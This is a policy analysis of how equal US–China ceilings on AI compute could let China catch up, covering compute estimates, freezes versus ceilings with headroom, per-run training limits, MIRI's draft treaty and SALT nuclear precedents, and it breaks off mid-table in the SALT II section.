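# Equal compute ceilings with room to grow: could AI caps let China catch up and still suit Washington?

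## AI compute, limits on it, and why a trailing power resists a freeze

AI compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence models. It comes from specialized chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centers. A compute cap is an agreed limit on a country's AI compute or on how its developers use it. More than four fifths of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States or China, and the two countries have never agreed on a cap.

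The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, on the best available figures, so an agreement that froze both countries at their current levels would stop China from catching up. Negotiators could try to avoid that by setting one ceiling for both countries, well above what China has now, or by writing a timetable under which the United States waits while China builds. They could also limit growth instead of totals, adjust the ceiling as the technology changes, or give each side a way to reopen the deal. Each option depends on exactly what the parties count and how much of it each side has.

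### Why compute, and how analysts count it

A government worried about advanced AI has few things it can limit. Ideas spread, and anyone with access to a finished model can copy it. Chips are easier to control. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, they are the most important physical input to AI, and a single company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading-edge ones, mostly in Taiwan. Each chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, so a large cluster needs power and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Several governments already attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. US controls on chip exports to China also limit compute, but Washington imposes them without China's consent.

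Counting chips one by one would mislead, because they differ so much in speed. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines the conversion this way:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

An operation is one addition or multiplication, and "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

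A data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, run by Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, shows how these units relate. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then works out which Huawei chips would have been on sale in time to fill the buildings. It estimates that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together they equal 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists the site at 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second, 170 megawatts and $6.4 billion. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China, but the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute.

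Those are all measures of capacity. The compute used to train one model is the total number of operations performed, which equals the chips' peak operations per second, times the fraction of that peak they achieve in practice, times the number of seconds they run. If the Horinger site ran at 40% of its peak, an illustrative assumption, it would perform 10^26 operations in about 18 days.

The choice of unit would matter a good deal in a treaty. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, so a country that kept to a fixed number of chips but replaced them with new ones could have ten times the compute after five years. A cap in megawatts would let compute grow more slowly, since energy efficiency doubles roughly every 2.7 years, but it would favour the country with more efficient chips. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while a data center full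 of Nvidia's B200 chips, each worth 2.5 H100s, needs about 0.8 kilowatts. Under equal limits on power, a country with B200s would have well over twice the compute of a country with Ascend 910Cs.

H100-equivalents avoid both problems, but they measure only arithmetic, not memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under export rules that restricted arithmetic speed, and it counts for only 0.15 of an H100. Yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that the H20 is arguably the better chip for inference, the work of running a finished model. The world's capacity for running AI agents is also growing faster than its arithmetic capacity. It grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a cap set in H100-equivalents would miss part of that growth.

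### What each side has

China's compute can mean the chips on Chinese soil, the chips Chinese companies own, or the chips Chinese developers can use, and published estimates differ partly because they use different definitions.

The best figures on where AI compute is located come from customs records and estimates of Chinese production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The available estimates of the world total are close, at 17.1 million H100-equivalents in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* and about 20 million in the Epoch data that ChinaTalk used. If the total was 20 million, the United States had roughly 14 million at the end of 2025 and China roughly 2 million. Both amounts have grown a lot since, and the ratio of about seven to one is more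 durable than either.

The split by ownership is similar. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Some of their chips are in other countries, and Chinese customers use some of them. Chinese owners had around 11%, measured in gigawatts, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which used Epoch's ownership data. Their share of processing capacity would be somewhat lower, because Chinese chips use more power for the same amount of processing. The ownership data leave out smuggled chips.

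Epoch AI estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute, and the top of the range would be more than half.

For access, the most detailed attempt is ChinaTalk's, from April 2026. The newsletter added up every channel through which Chinese developers get compute:

| Channel | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
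|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access to data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute that Chinese models would need for training and daily use, was also near 2.8 million, though ChinaTalk claimed confidence only to within an order of magnitude. Without remote access, the total drops to about 1.8 million, close to the 2 million that the location data imply. The sources therefore roughly agree on how much compute is inside China but disagree on how to treat the rented machines in places like Malaysia, which a treaty would have to assign to somebody.

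A newer estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is higher. In October 2026 it put China's access at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them through foreign clouds, and expected 8.8 million in 2027. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, reports these figures in a summary of a *South China Morning Post* story. Some of the rise since ChinaTalk's count must be real growth and some must come from differences in method, but the summary does not show how much comes from each.

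China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). One petaflop is 10^15 operations per second. That total equals about 0.8 million H100-equivalents if it refers to 8-bit operations, and about 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit operations, which chips perform at half the speed. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) reports that the total had passed 2.45 million petaflops by the end of July 2026. If the official figures refer to 16-bit operations, they are consistent with the outside estimates.

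China looks much closer when measured by electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi 2026) tracked data centers building by building and found 56 gigawatts of capacity in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of little more than two to one. But these totals include data centers of every kind, many of them built for ordinary computing, and vacancy rates in China are high. They are therefore better evidence of where chips could be installed than of where they are now. The article also notes that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

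Estimates of China's compute are therefore very uncertain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated their own data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because so much of the country's infrastructure is opaque. But the United States is clearly ahead. Even if China's compute at the end of 2025, including rented machines, was at the top of ChinaTalk's range, the United States would still have had about three times as much.

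### Stock caps, per-run limits, ceilings and freezes

A stock cap limits the total AI compute a country holds. A per-run limit restricts the number of operations used to train any single model, but not the country's total compute.

Under a limit of 10^26 operations per training run, a cluster the size of Horinger would reach the limit in 18 days. With holdings of 14 million H100-equivalents, the United States could run about 170 such clusters side by side, while China, with 2 million, could run about 25. Neither could train a model with more than 10^26 operations, so they would be equal on that measure, but the United States could still train seven times as many models, and run seven times as many experiments and copies of the resulting models. A cap on each country's total stock of chips would limit all of these activities. It would also be far more burdensome, because the chips used to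 train dangerous models are also used to serve customers, and a country at its limit would have to choose between the two. Inspectors can verify a stock cap by counting chips and buildings, whereas a training run leaves little trace outside the data center, and a developer might disguise one large run as several small ones.

Whichever quantity the parties cap, they also have to set a ceiling, the amount that a party may not exceed. A party's headroom is the difference between its ceiling and what it has now. A freeze sets each party's ceiling at what it has on the day the agreement begins, 14 million for the United States and 2 million for China, so neither has any headroom. A common ceiling of 20 million would give the United States headroom of 6 million and China 18 million.

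### The objection to a freeze

A freeze has an obvious attraction. It is simple, it asks nobody to destroy anything, and it takes effect at once. The case against it, from the trailing power's side, runs as follows:

1. Compute drives capability. A country with more of it can train stronger models and put more of them to work.
2. The United States has far more compute than China.
3. A freeze fixes the ratio between them for as long as it lasts.
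4. So both countries give up growth, but only China gives up the chance to draw level. It pays with its future position.

The second premise is secure, but the first is more complicated. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's compute for training, a wider gap than the one in total holdings, yet it puts the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind the best American ones. If compute alone determined model quality, that lag should be much longer. The institute attributes the short lag largely to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The US government has accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively and maliciously, and Beijing rejects the charge. Distillation can keep a follower close, but it requires a better model to learn from, so it is a poor way to take the lead. It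 also doesn't help with running models. A country that wants millions of AI agents at work in its laboratories, companies and armed forces needs the chips to run them, however it got the model. The first premise therefore holds better for AI at scale than for the quality of the single best system, and the objection still stands in that form.

The third premise is true by definition, but it invites a comparison with the wrong alternative. A freeze costs China the chance to catch up only if China would otherwise have been catching up. Let R be the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and let each country's stock multiply every year by a constant factor, g for the United States and h for China. The number of years to parity is then

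T = ln R ÷ ln(h ÷ g)

if h is larger than g. If it is not, parity never comes. China's official total grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, which makes h about 2.77. World compute grew about 2.6-fold in a year, and most of it is American, so 2.6 will do for g. Starting from a ratio of 7.2, parity would take 31 years. The two growth rates come from different kinds of data, and small changes in either move the answer a lot: if China managed to quadruple its stock every year, it would need less than five. Beijing's own plan points the other way. Its target of 9,800 exaflops by 2030 is four times the level of July 2026, or growth of roughly 1.4-fold a year, and if American growth stayed anywhere near its present rate the gap would widen enormously. Europe 2031 is more hopeful for China and assumes a rise from 11% of world compute to about 15% by 2031. That is still a long way from parity.

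On that arithmetic, a freeze might leave China better placed than no agreement, since it would stop the leader too. An American negotiator would certainly make this point. But the objection still stands, because present trends depend on things that could change, above all China's chip output and US export controls. A government that expects its chip industry to mature in ten years would be giving up that prospect and formally accepting a seven-to-one ratio. It would also have to consider that if the freeze collapsed after five years, the United States would resume building from a base seven times as large.

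Equal ceilings would also ease a practical difficulty with a freeze, which needs a starting figure for each country. Nobody outside China knows China's figure to within a factor of two, so Beijing would have to declare its holdings. Declaring chips smuggled in breach of US export law would confirm the smuggling, but leaving them out would lock in a lower ceiling. If both sides expected a freeze, each would also have reason to buy as many chips as it could before the freeze began. A common ceiling would not depend on what either country held at the start, although inspectors would still need to know when a country was getting close to it.

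### Where the talks stand

The United States and China are discussing AI, but the agreements they have announced do not cover compute. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House described the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), and the next exchange was due by November. Both governments confirmed that they had also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what would count as an incident.

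Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote almost immediately that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". He would probably see a compute cap with foreign inspectors as such a scheme.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described would not limit how many chips a country could have. In the same interview Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Earlier that week the Commerce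 Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Because a freeze would preserve the American lead in AI compute, a US government that wants to stay ahead could accept it more easily than most other caps, but a Chinese government would find it hard to sign. Can a cap slow both countries without locking in who is ahead?

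## How an equal ceiling with headroom works and how high to set it

An equal ceiling can let the trailing power catch up if it leaves enough room at the start. Both parties accept the same limit on compute, which negotiators set above what the trailing power has when the agreement begins. The trailing power may then build up to the ceiling, and so may the leader if it has any room left. The height of the ceiling determines what each side gives up and how soon.

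Let L be the leader's holdings, F the trailing power's and C the ceiling. The design needs C to be larger than F, which leaves three possibilities:

| Ceiling | Leader | Trailing power |
|---|---|---|
| Above both holdings (C > L) | May grow to C, then stops | May grow to C, which takes longer, then stops |
| Level with the leader (C = L) | Stops on the first day | May grow until it matches the leader |
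| Between the two (F < C < L) | Must take L − C out of use | May grow to C, a shorter distance |

Wherever the ceiling C is set, the trailing power gives up the right to build past it, and so any chance of taking the lead, but keeps every chip it already has. The leader always gives up its lead eventually. If the ceiling equals its current holdings, it also gives up growth from the first day, and if the ceiling is lower, it loses machines its companies have already paid for.

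### A worked example

Suppose that the leader has 100 units of compute, the trailing power has 10, and they agree on a ceiling of 120. Ten to one is a rounder ratio than the seven to one that the location data suggest, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses it for the American advantage. Suppose also that each country would otherwise multiply its compute by 2.5 every year, slightly less than the recent growth of the world total. A country that starts with S units and grows by a factor of g each year reaches the ceiling after

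T = ln(C ÷ S) ÷ ln g

years. For the leader that is ln(1.2) ÷ ln(2.5), or about 0.2 years. For the trailing power it is ln(12) ÷ ln(2.5), or about 2.7 years.

| Years from the start | Leader | Trailing power | Ratio | Leader with no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 120 | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| 1 | 120 | 25 | 4.8 | 250 |
| 2 | 120 | 62.5 | 1.9 | 625 |
| 2.7 | 120 | 120 | 1 | 1,200 |

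For the first ten weeks, the agreement changes nothing. For the next two and a half years, it limits only the leader, which ends that period with a tenth of the compute it would have had without a deal. The trailing power has the same compute it would have had anyway until it reaches parity, when the ceiling starts to limit it too.

The trailing power may well grow more slowly than this. It would need about 6.1 years to reach 120 if it grows 1.5-fold a year, and about 7.5 years at the 1.4-fold rate that Beijing's plan for 2030 implies. That is a long wait, but without an agreement a country growing 1.5-fold a year would never catch a rival growing 2.5-fold. The ceiling would let it catch up eventually, as long as it can obtain the chips.

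### Too high or too low

The same formula gives the results for other ceilings, with the leader still growing 2.5-fold a year:

| Ceiling | Leader | Years until the trailing power arrives, growing 2.5-fold | Growing 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Gives up half its compute | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 100 | Stops at once | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 120 | Stops after 0.2 years | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| 250 | Stops after 1 year | 3.5 | 7.9 |
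| 1,000 | Stops after 2.5 years | 5.0 | 11.4 |

A ceiling of 1,000 would be easy to sign, because it would restrain nobody for two and a half years. By then both countries would have ten times as much compute as at the start. If they wanted the agreement because they feared what AI might be able to do by then, it would come too late. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) likewise observes that raising a limit on training far enough is equivalent to ending the agreement. A ceiling of 50 would slow the leader immediately, but an American president would have to tell companies to switch off half of their AI chips while China went on installing new ones.

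A mid-range ceiling would still make the leader stop growing while the other country catches up. If both countries grow at the same rate, this period lasts ln(L ÷ F) ÷ ln g years, about 2.5 in the example, for any ceiling at or above the leader's holdings. Each doubling of the ceiling delays its start by about nine months. If the trailing country grows more slowly than the leader, a higher ceiling also makes the period longer. In both cases, an American negotiator who objects to standing still while China catches up could delay that period by asking for a higher ceiling, but not shorten it.

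The number also goes out of date quickly. If the parties settle on 120 units and take a year to ratify the treaty, the leader will have 250 when it takes effect, so a ceiling meant to leave both sides room to grow would force the leader to give up more than half of its compute. The United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and at 2.5-fold annual growth it would have passed a ceiling of 20 million by about May 2026. Negotiators could define the ceiling as a multiple of what the leader declares on the first day, say 1.2 times, but then the leader could raise it by buying more chips before that day. They could also temporarily freeze new installations while they talk.

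### What the ceiling counts

All of this assumes that the parties have a settled definition of a "unit". The United States has about seven times China's compute in total and, by the Institute for Progress estimate, 16 times its compute for training, but only a little over twice its data center power. With growth of 2.5-fold a year, it would take three years to close a gap of 16 to one and less than a year to close a gap of 2.3 to one. Each government would have reason to argue for the measure that suits it.

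Power is the easiest of these to observe from outside. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that Washington and Beijing limit the gigawatts of additional data centers each may build. They would also have to declare sites of a gigawatt or more, as countries declare nuclear facilities. Other nations could receive larger allowances because they are far behind. Since the proposal limits additions, equal allowances would narrow the relative gap without closing it. If each country added 10 gigawatts to its present capacity, the ratio between them would fall from 2.3 to 1.9.

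An equal limit on total power would favour the United States, because Chinese chips need substantially more power than American ones, as the American AI developer Anthropic pointed out in a 2025 submission on export rules. If China used Horinger's chips and the United States used Nvidia's B200s, a power ceiling that allowed 120 units of American compute would allow about 46 units of Chinese compute. But China might reach its limit sooner. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* finds the United States ahead in data center power today but suggests that China's energy base and central planning may put it in a better position to expand. The United States might therefore end up behind on power.

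A per-run limit would restrict both countries in training individual models, the activity where they are closest. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that China can still train competitive models because it can concentrate its limited compute on individual high-priority projects.

The parties could also cap only the compute they use for AI research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research and development through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. A cap on research compute would directly address that concern while letting companies serve customers without limit. But the same chips can do both jobs, and a company could switch a data center from serving customers to research by changing its software. A party could therefore exceed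 this ceiling in a day, whereas exceeding a ceiling on total chips would take months of buying and construction.

Some plans set worldwide compute caps for particular uses. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* does this for running finished models, according to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* The scenario allows 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer services that keep no record of what users write, 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee of privacy, and 100 billion with no such guarantee. These totals don't specify each country's share, so the parties would need a second rule to make the caps equal.

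Washington once set an equal ceiling unilaterally, in an export rule it later rescinded. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), the rule gave every country in a middle tier, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, the same import allowance for 2025 to 2027. The allowance was 790 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles, or about 50,000 H100s. Weaker chips such as the H20 did not count. A country could double its allowance by adopting US chip controls, or avoid the limit altogether by working with cloud companies that Washington had vetted. Because of these exceptions, two countries with the same allowance might have ended up with very different amounts of compute.

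A January 2026 rule limited the number of H200 chips Nvidia could sell to China to half the number it sold to American customers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) estimated that Americans had bought 1.7 million, which would let China buy up to 850,000. A rule like this can't move the ratio between the two countries toward one, as an equal ceiling does, because every increase in China's allowance requires an American purchase twice as large.

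### Declaring what each side has

Even with a common ceiling, the parties need to declare their chips. Otherwise the leader can't show that it has stopped at the ceiling or made a cut, and nobody can tell how much room the trailing power has left. The most detailed proposed procedure is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. It gives each country 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, with the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of its chips. The country must then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, since an owner might repair them.

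Only part of such a register could be checked against public data. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to a company and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips are unaccounted for. They think satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them, but are much less reliable for smaller sites.

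A high cap on chip stocks tolerates errors in the declarations fairly well. A million undeclared H100s in China would be a serious problem under a freeze, because they would add half to its estimated holdings at the end of 2025. Under a common ceiling of 20 million, they would let China exceed the limit by only 5%. Such errors matter more for a limit on single training runs, which even a small absolute number of hidden chips can break. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 undeclared H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations, the largest that their draft allows, in little more than a day.

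Smuggled chips are especially likely to be missed in a count. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that they often lack the sales and financial records that would lead investigators to other chips. The people who bought and sold them would also have a legal reason to keep quiet, unless the parties agreed to count chips without asking how they had arrived. Barnett also warns that governments might refuse to let inspectors into military data centers, which would affect the American declaration as much as the Chinese one.

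Chips abroad raise a question of definition. Just Security, a law and policy journal, described a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 planned to build with several American firms. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, it could eventually hold up to 2.5 million B200 chips, or about 6.3 million H100-equivalents. That is three times what China had at the end of 2025. The treaty could assign those chips in at least three ways:

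- By territory, they count toward the United Arab Emirates, which would not be a party to a two-country deal. Both the United States and China could then keep growing by building abroad.
- By ownership, part of the campus counts toward the United States, in proportion to what American companies own. The roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese developers rent abroad count toward whoever owns the machines, often American companies.
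- By use, those rented machines count toward China, and inspectors need the customer records of every large cloud company.

Counting chips by who uses them rather than who owns them changes China's total by about a million H100-equivalents, half of what it has at home. Counting the whole Abu Dhabi campus toward the US total would use up all the headroom that a 20-million ceiling would have left the United States at the end of 2025. MIRI's draft counts chips by territory and tries to close the loophole by bringing in nearly every country and denying chips to those that stay out.

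### The per-run limits that researchers have proposed

Most published proposals to limit AI internationally cap training runs and put no number on a country's total compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found four that name a figure. The four are the MIRI draft, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and the "Global Compute Pause Button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the last as combining caps on operations, offline licensing of chips and chip registries.

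| Proposal | Prohibited above (operations per run) | Licensed or monitored above | Prohibited above (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | none given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 |

The strictest and loosest limits on total operations differ by a factor of a thousand. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in under three hours but would need almost four months to reach 10^27. Whether a data center complies with a limit on speed can depend on the precision of the numbers it uses. Horinger can perform 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second with 8-bit numbers and half as many with 16-bit numbers. If Aguirre's limit applied to whole data centers, Horinger would exceed it when counted in 8-bit operations but not in 16-bit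 operations.

Epoch AI has put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10^26 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24. Chinese developers may have trained larger models since, but if these two figures represent the two countries, then of the proposed limits, only 10^27 leaves both of them headroom. Under that limit, American developers could double their largest run, and DeepSeek could multiply its own by more than 300. Under a limit of 10^25, American developers would have to cut their largest runs 50-fold, while DeepSeek could still triple its own. At 10^24, both would have to cut.

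### MIRI's draft agreement

The MIRI draft sets an equal limit with no headroom. Scher and colleagues want to stop developers from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe to do so. They think this may take decades. Nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, so they choose a level at which they expect models to be harmless, with some margin for better algorithms. By their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 operations by mid-2025.

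The draft divides training into three bands. Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train freely. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Above 10^24, training is illegal except for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement, because otherwise a developer could keep improving an old model that was already well over the limit.

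To enforce these limits, the draft also controls the chips. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility under monitoring. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so an undeclared cluster below the cutoff is too slow to help much with cheating. Factories may keep making AI chips as long as inspectors can track each one. The draft does not cap a country's total, though the governing council may limit annual production to prevent stockpiling.

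That council starts with two members, the United States and China. It acts only by consensus, and either member can veto decisions by the technical body that runs the inspections and proposes changes to the thresholds. The draft also bans research into more capable general AI, since better algorithms would let developers do more with the same number of operations. Finke agrees that even a training compute limit set below common practice would not stop progress without further measures. The draft permits sanctions against a country that tries to build superintelligence anyway and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on its data centers.

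The draft sets its ceiling below what both countries already do, so both would have to cut. A higher ceiling would restrain either nobody or only the leader. The United States would cut more because its largest runs are bigger, but afterwards both countries would face the same rules and hold the same veto. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

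The draft gives up less of that lead than this suggests, because its limits apply to new training and companies may go on using the models they already have. American companies could keep running models trained with 10^26 operations or more, while Chinese developers who had not yet trained anything on that scale could no longer do so legally. Since the draft doesn't cap total compute, the United States could also run about seven times as many copies as China. In these respects the draft resembles a freeze, and a Chinese negotiator would probably raise the same objections. But the draft also presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, so China could buy American chips far more freely than it can now. Chipmaking equipment gets no such presumption, and either government could block a sale.

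Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such a deal. They suggest reaching one in stages, starting with joint declarations and limited disclosure of chip locations. Advance notice of large training runs would come next, and the two governments would negotiate the ban on training above 10^24 operations only after that.

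## Equal ceilings in the nuclear treaties, from SALT to New START

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their nuclear missiles with something close to a freeze, and two and a half years later they agreed to replace it with equal ceilings. The freeze was the Interim Agreement of May 1972, from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, it held the Americans to their 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviets to their 1,618. The Americans could go from 656 submarine launch tubes to 710 and the Soviets from 740 to 950, but only by scrapping older launchers, so the totals stayed at about 1,710 and 2,360. *Congressional Joint Resolution on the Interim Agreement* (1973) reprints the law Congress passed in September 1972 to approve the agreement. An amendment to that law by Senator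 Henry Jackson asked the president to make sure that no later treaty gave the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union.

The agreement left the Soviet Union ahead in missile launchers and in throw weight, the total load that a side's missiles could carry. But it did not limit bombers or MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. The United States was ahead in both, so each country led on some counts and trailed on others. In the talks that followed, Washington insisted on equal numbers of launchers and Moscow refused to accept a lower limit on MIRVs.

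### How the two sides reached equal numbers

The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, describes how a panel of American officials compared three equal ceilings on delivery vehicles (missile launchers and heavy bombers) in late 1972. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, chaired the panel. He thought a ceiling of 2,500, the Soviet level, would be the easiest to negotiate, but he wasn't sure Congress would pay to build up to it. A ceiling of 2,200, the American level, would require only the Soviets to cut, and he doubted that they would. A ceiling of about 1,500 would require large cuts by both sides, and the panel thought this option needed more study. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, preferred equality even at 2,500 to any agreement that gave the Soviets more launchers.

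Jackson later proposed an equal ceiling of 1,760 launchers. In a memorandum attached to *Letter From President Nixon to Senator Henry Jackson*, Kissinger objected that the Soviets would have to give up more than twice as many launchers as the Americans and would refuse.

In October 1974 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered ceilings of 2,400 launchers for his side and 2,200 for the Americans. He justified the difference as compensation for British and French submarine missiles. Kissinger told the new president, Gerald Ford, that the offer was militarily harmless because the United States planned to have only 1,976 launchers. Reaching even 2,200 would mean keeping obsolete weapons or buying unnecessary ones. But Kissinger expected a bad political reaction to the lower number and advised Ford to press for equality. Brezhnev was willing to give the Americans the right to 2,400 in 1985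 if they agreed not to use it.

Moscow was just as stubborn about MIRVs, where it was far behind. In May 1973 Washington proposed freezing MIRVs on land-based missiles, which would have left the United States with about 350 such missiles and the Soviet Union with none. The Soviets made no counterproposal for five months, and in August they successfully tested their first MIRV. In June 1974 they also rejected Nixon's offer of ceilings of 1,100 MIRVed missiles for the United States and 700 for the Soviet Union. That November, at Vladivostok, Ford and Brezhnev agreed on 2,400 delivery vehicles and 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each side. The *Aide-Mémoire* that the two governments exchanged, published by the Office of the Historian, bases these limits on "equality and equal security".

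This is the nearest nuclear parallel to the choice China would face over compute. The Soviet Union, then the trailing power, refused a freeze, then refused a higher ceiling for the leader, and finally accepted an equal ceiling far above what it had. But by then it had working MIRVs and several new missiles to put them on, so it could refuse a freeze, confident that it would soon be catching up. China would need similar confidence in its chip industry.

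The American concession was modest. In *SALT Fact Sheet*, an internal memorandum to Kissinger enclosing a fact sheet for the press, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt (1974) noted that the United States planned to have 1,450 MIRVed missiles by 1983. The ceiling of 1,320 cut that plan by about 10% and required no dismantling of MIRVed missiles. Kissinger had proposed a staged version, in which the Americans would stay at 2,200 launchers through 1983 while the Soviets kept their MIRVed missiles 200 below the final ceiling. In the end, both ceilings were to apply for the whole term of the agreement.

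### Who had headroom under SALT II

Ford hoped to sign a treaty based on the Vladivostok numbers in 1975. His successor, Jimmy Carter, signed it in June 1979. Much of the delay came from disputes over what the ceilings covered. The Americans wanted to count the Soviet Backfire bomber, which Moscow said was not meant for intercontinental missions. The Soviets wanted to count American cruise missiles, and their ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, complained that Washington could otherwise deploy 11,000 "free warheads". In the final deal, the Backfire stayed outside the ceiling in return for Brezhnev's assurance that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. Bombers with long-range cruise missiles counted toward the limit of 1,320.

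Satellite images could show how many silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. American negotiators therefore proposed counting every missile of a given type as MIRVed once its owner had tested that type with MIRVs. Inspectors of a compute cap could likewise count every chip capable of training, even if its owner uses it only to serve customers.

The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* gives the treaty's limits, and the Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces what each country declared on the day of signing. Together they show how much room each had:

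| Ceiling for each side | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|
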